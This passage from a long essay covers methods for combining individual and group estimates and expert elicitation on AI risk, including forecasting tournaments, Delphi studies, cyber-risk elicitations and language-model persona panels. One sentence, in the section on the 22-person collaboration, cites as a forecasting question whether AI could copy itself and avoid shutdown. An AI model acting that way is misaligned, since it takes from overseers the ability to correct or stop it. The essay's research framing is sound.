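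The average of four groups' consensus answers had an error 49% smaller than that of the average of all 1,400 first estimates. An average of 1,400 estimates has very little noise left, so most of its error must be bias. Four consensus answers could beat it only if discussion had reduced the bias. On questions that people hadn't discussed, second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so thinking again wasn't enough to explain the improvement.

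Participants in a smaller laboratory version said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. The groups in the auditorium also did better than seven formulas that Navajas and colleagues applied to members' first answers, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. But for the large crowd, the researchers used a mean and removed only extreme outliers. A median of all 1,400 answers might have been harder to beat.

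The result is less encouraging for an organisation with a single committee, because one group's consensus was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first estimates. Discussion brought estimates within a group closer together but pushed different groups' estimates further apart, so the gain appeared only when the researchers averaged several groups. Private second estimates were more accurate overall than consensus answers, though this varied by question. Taking each second estimate from a different group reduced the error by 26% on average compared with taking whole groups. Five second estimates from five separate groups were more accurate than the average of everyone's first estimates.

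After members exchange reasons, the group should usually combine their final private estimates and keep the first ones as a record of how much they disagreed before the discussion. If the two rounds differ greatly and nobody can name the fact or argument that caused the change, the group may have herded.

Agreement among the first estimates is only a weak reason to skip discussion. Dalkey found that medians that started out very accurate tended to get worse in the second round, and that closer agreement in the first round went with smaller errors on average. But the link between agreement and accuracy was weak for individual questions. Kahneman's textbook team agreed closely in its first round, and its estimates were off by years.

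### Forecasting teams in the Good Judgment Project

The largest test of teamwork in forecasting came from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led. It competed in a four-year tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events, usually with outcomes that would be known within months, and could update their estimates as news arrived. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to online teams.

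The teams were more accurate, and Tetlock later put their first-year advantage at 23%. Gürçay and colleagues, all of whom worked on the project, write that team members shared information and reasons, motivated each other and corrected obvious errors in each other's forecasts.

But the project did not test whether forecasters should judge independently first. Team members could see and debate their teammates' forecasts, and the published design did not require them to enter their own before looking, though some may have done so. The comparison shows that well-organised teams beat isolated individuals, but not whether the teams would have done even better if everyone had started with a private forecast.

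The project also put its most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams together. Those teams did extremely well, but their results reflect both teamwork and the selection of good forecasters.

Team members didn't have to agree on a number. Each entered a personal probability, and the project's statisticians combined them. Their best-known method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the result away from 50%. One way to do this is to raise the odds to a power:

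final odds = (average odds)ᵃ

In the earlier example, each of five people gave odds of 2 to 1. If they had the same evidence, *a* should be 1, and the group's answer stays at 2 to 1, or 67%. If their evidence was completely separate, *a* should be 5, which gives 32 to 1, or 97%. Real groups are somewhere in between, and statisticians can estimate *a* from past questions. Teams that have already pooled their evidence need a smaller *a*, because each member's forecast already includes what the others know.

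In 2021, Ville Satopää, working with Tetlock, Mellers and Marat Salikhov, analyzed why the project's methods had worked. They divided the gains from training, teamwork and selecting good forecasters into the parts due to less bias, more information and less noise (variation in forecasts unrelated to what actually happens). Lower noise contributed consistently to the gains from all three methods.

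This makes the case for teams a little weaker than it looks from the raw accuracy figures. Averaging independent forecasts also removes noise, and it takes much less time than a debate. Teams add something averaging can't when they reduce shared bias or bring in new information.

### Mean, median or geometric mean

The choice of formula matters most when answers vary by large factors. Suppose five people estimate a cost at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The mean is 620, while the median and geometric mean are both 400. If the last person accidentally adds a zero and writes 16,000, the mean jumps to 3,500 and the geometric mean rises to 634, but the median stays at 400.

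Dalkey's students sometimes gave answers to the same question that differed by a factor of 10,000. Their first estimates were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A geometric mean should do well with such estimates, but the median was slightly more accurate. The geometric mean also fails if an answer is zero or negative, which was possible for a question Dalkey's team included by accident, about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Florida.

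The median is a good default for quantities like these, especially if some people may have misread the question. But it ignores how far a dissenter's estimate is from the rest, even when the dissenter is the only person who knows about the energy price cap. This matters less after a good discussion, because the others have had a chance to revise their estimates. The mean uses more of the information in the estimates when they are spread fairly symmetrically and nobody has made a gross error.

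For small probabilities, the formulas can give very different results. If three people say 1%, 10% and 50%, the mean is about 20%, the median is 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. The person who said 50% accounts for most of the mean. A group should choose its formula before seeing the answers, so that no one can pick the result they prefer.

Giving better members more weight often changes little. In 1972 Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein compared eight weighting schemes for groups of nine people who had forecast well. Most used past scores in some way, one gave everyone equal weight, and another weighted people by their participant number. The differences were small. Most committees also lack the many scored forecasts per person that the Good Judgment Project had.

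### How the procedure goes wrong

People may defend a number just because they have written it down. Some stubbornness is useful, since the people who held firm in Dalkey's experiments tended to be more accurate, but a member who has missed something important needs to be able to change their estimate. Private second estimates let people change their minds without admitting it in public. Asking for a range may help too. In an experiment without a control group, Dalkey asked 30 people for low, middle and high estimates, and the group's median improved on 10 questions and got worse on one, the best improvement in the series. In a similar experiment with a control group, the advantage was not statistically significant.

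Anonymity often fails, particularly in small groups where people recognise each other's opinions or writing style. Members can also claim authority without giving their names. In Boje and Murnighan's experiment, students tried to influence others by mentioning that they had taken an astronomy course or handled money in a bank. An organiser could cut such remarks and keep the facts, but Boje and Murnighan copied every note word for word, so their experiment can't show whether editing would have helped.

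If Julia, the group's leader, told her colleagues last week that she expects 4%, asking for private estimates now is too late to keep her number from influencing theirs. Duke's advice that leaders withhold their opinions works only if they start early enough. Otherwise the group needs some estimates from people who haven't heard the leader's view. Navajas and colleagues got more accurate estimates by combining answers from separate groups, which supports this, although their groups had no leader.

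The organiser's summary can also steer people. In Dalkey's experiments, the median acted as a target, and unexpectedly many people moved exactly to the nearest edge of the middle half of the estimates. Asking only outliers for reasons adds to the pressure, because anyone who moves inside that range no longer has to explain themselves. Dalkey suggested telling each person only where their estimate ranked in the group, so that they would have no number to copy. When he and his colleagues tried this, the answers improved about as much as with medians and ranges. A group worried about steering can leave the median out of its feedback, apparently without losing accuracy, and ask people in the middle for their reasons too.

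## Expert elicitation on AI risk

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project usually learned within months whether their forecasts were right. Nobody can check like this whether AI has a 1% or a 20% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, so anyone who wants a number has to collect opinions, a process called expert elicitation. Since 2022, several research groups have done this by asking for private estimates first and then letting participants see or discuss each other's.

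### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on the dangers it covered, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Everyone first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later stages brought the two together, and people could revise their forecasts as they went.

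The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Secondary accounts sometimes confuse these figures with those for extinction from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives those as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. For a catastrophe from any cause that would kill about a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%.

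The institute that ran the tournament could not score forecasts for 2100, so it paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months.

They argue that this would be puzzling if people had been weighing the evidence methodically. More probably, participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Their forecasts fit this explanation but don't prove it, because someone who expects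 the danger to arrive late would show the same pattern.

Participants gave simpler explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details, and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Elsewhere, participants complained that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion, and that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions.

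Participants worked alone in the first stage of the tournament, but they were still exposed to other people's forecasts. The briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them 5%. In a separate survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this, but the tournament hadn't tested whether they were.

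### The follow-up with 22 people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a smaller, more intensive project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues then ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at the project's funder and people in the effective altruism community. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

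Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Events outside the discussion caused some of this movement. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

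Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding and lack of effort probably explain little of the disagreement. They agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median forecasts of 88% and 90%, but started from different assumptions about what would follow. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group thought of the many species that died out after humans arrived.

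Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Another highly informative question was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mainly treat this as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply conform. Either way, estimates that people revise because their colleagues did are not independent evidence.

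When two groups are this far apart, the combined estimate depends heavily on the formula. The mean of the two final medians is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. Taking the median of all 22 people doesn't solve the problem, because with eleven on each side, one extra recruit could determine which group the median comes from.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that used anonymous questionnaires instead of conversation. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. After each of the first two rounds, participants saw histograms of everyone's answers and the written reasons, without names.

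From a list of 24 risks, experts rated only those they considered themselves qualified to judge. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming companies and governments took no new measures, experts put the probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% on average, and the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%.

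These figures are much higher than the tournament's, partly because the two studies defined catastrophe differently. In the tournament, it meant about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's definition was broad enough that experts could have different events in mind, such as a financial loss or the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

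The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which shows how much the average might vary if the researchers had drawn other experts from the same kind of pool. It doesn't account for a pool that is too worried or too relaxed overall. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. Others came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. People who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer, and hiding participants' names from each other doesn't correct for that.

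The article's results don't include how far people's answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much agreement existed before anyone saw the histograms. Small movements would be hard to interpret even if they were included, because the later questionnaires came with each person's previous answers filled in to save time. This may have anchored people to their own first estimates, and it made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option.

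The five-year period ends in 2030, but even then the forecasts will be hard to score. If dangerous capabilities cause no catastrophe by that date, the outcome will still be quite compatible with a forecast of 21.5%.

### Cyber-risk estimates with the IDEA protocol

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, used the IDEA protocol for narrower questions. In the first study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts saw five test tasks of increasing difficulty, and for each one assumed it was the hardest the model could solve. They also knew that forecasters had put the probability without a model at 25%.

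The researchers invited twenty people, and seven appear in the published table of estimates. Participants worked in two groups, with people from the same organisation in different groups. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read and make a private estimate, five minutes to see and discuss their group's estimates, and two and a half minutes to revise.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) calculate in *Scalable Delphi* that the two groups ended up an average of 16.6 percentage points apart. (This is Tobias Lorenz, not the Lorenz of the Zurich experiment.) Group A thought a model able to solve hard tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while Group B thought tidy test problems had little to do with the messy work of a real attack.

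According to the published estimates, six of the seven experts privately gave figures between 25% and 35% on the first task. The seventh gave 75% but moved to 30% after the discussion, which probably cleared up a misreading of the question. On the second and third tasks, discussion narrowed the difference between the groups' averages by a point or two. On the fourth task, the private estimates were 40%, 55% and 60% in group A, and 32% and 35% in group B. Discussion brought group A's members to between 55% and 60% and both remaining members of group B to 33%, so the difference between the averages grew from 18 to 25 points.

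This pattern could be chance because so few people took part, though Navajas and colleagues saw the same one in Buenos Aires. If Murray and colleagues had convened only one group, they would have had a tidier estimate but would not have seen how much it depended on who took part.

The private estimates were also less independent than they look. By the second task, everyone had heard the rest of their group explain their reasoning on the first. The experts had also all seen the same 25% figure, and three of the 14 private estimates on the first two tasks were within one percentage point of it. Those three estimates may reflect a sensible judgment that an easy task adds little, or they may reflect anchoring. Some participants said they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time the tasks got harder.

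The second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), removed the first of these problems by having experts make all their first estimates in their own time before anyone met. The researchers approached 43 people and only nine agreed, perhaps because the work was heavy. A ransomware scenario had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, and each best guess needed a range, a confidence level and a reason. Superforecasters then led an online workshop, and the experts privately estimated everything again.

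The spread of the experts' answers, by Lorenz and Fritz's measure, fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. Nobody can observe the true values, so it is unclear whether the answers also became more accurate. The answers also showed signs of noise. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, which implies that AI would hinder the attackers.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they should if they treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts apparently knew when they were outliers and widened their ranges, while others hardly did.

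### Panels of language models

Having nine experts each make 50 estimates twice is slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models to simulate experts. Lorenz and Fritz gave one model five personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The personas then went through a Delphi process organised by a language model.

The method worked well on questions with known answers. Given other AI systems' scores on a test of hacking skills, panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 predicted a missing score with an average error between 4.5 and 6.1 points. Using the other systems' average score as the prediction gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But a missing score in a table is easier to infer than the effect of a future AI system on crime, so these tests support the method only indirectly.

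The panels were much less successful at producing independent opinions. On the ransomware questions, first estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while those from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points. After feedback, the personas on one model were only 0.5 points apart, but the gap between models was still 4.4 points.

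The personas on each panel agree to within half a point, but the two panels differ by more than four points, so the personas can't all be close to the truth. The personas on at least one model must share an error, and by the correlation formula, adding more of them would do little to reduce it. In a separate test, replacing the varied personas with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's average by only two or three points.

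In one case, the briefing for a question about ransom payments said that 30% of victims paid, and that those who did paid $550,000. Four of the five personas on each model started by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000, although the question was about the size of a payment. Once the researchers made the wording explicit, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Using two different models didn't prevent the mistake, because both received the same ambiguous briefing.

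Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first round and the disagreement between models, instead of the final spread.

| Study | What people or models recorded first | What they then saw | Movement | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | Forecasts made alone | Team members' forecasts and arguments | Little between the two sides | Near-term questions only |
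| 272-expert Delphi | Anonymous ratings | Histograms and reasons | Not in the article's results | None before 2030 |
| Malware study | An estimate before each discussion | Their group's estimates and arguments | Groups settled on different answers | None |
| Ransomware study | All estimates before the workshop | Other experts' estimates and reasons | Spread fell by a quarter | None |
| Language-model panels | Each persona's estimate | Anonymous summary | Personas went from 2.4 to 0.5 points apart | Known test scores |

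### Errors that experts share

People can also make the same error without getting the same briefing, if they have learned from the same history or made the same assumptions about how fast things change. The tournament's near-term questions test this, because 38 of its 172 forecasts now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those outcomes with what people expected.

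Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across three standard tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

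The median forecast was still about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, as one would expect if combining forecasts removed noise. But it did not reliably beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and it couldn't correct for nearly everyone underestimating how fast AI would improve.

Faster progress in language models affects all four questions about AI, so they are not four separate tests. But forecasters have underestimated AI progress in other periods too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored forecasts from the following years and found that superforecasters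 and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd had argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many people accused Todd of buying into company leaders' hype. Yet the article's projections of existing trends to the end of 2026 also proved too slow.

Other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Todd found the leaders of AI companies slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. If a panel had included such people as well as superforecasters, some of their errors would have cancelled out. Adding more superforecasters would not have had that effect, even if they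 had all kept their first estimates private.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their views on long-term risks. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Their near-term accuracy so far gives little reason to prefer the experts' extinction estimate of 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.
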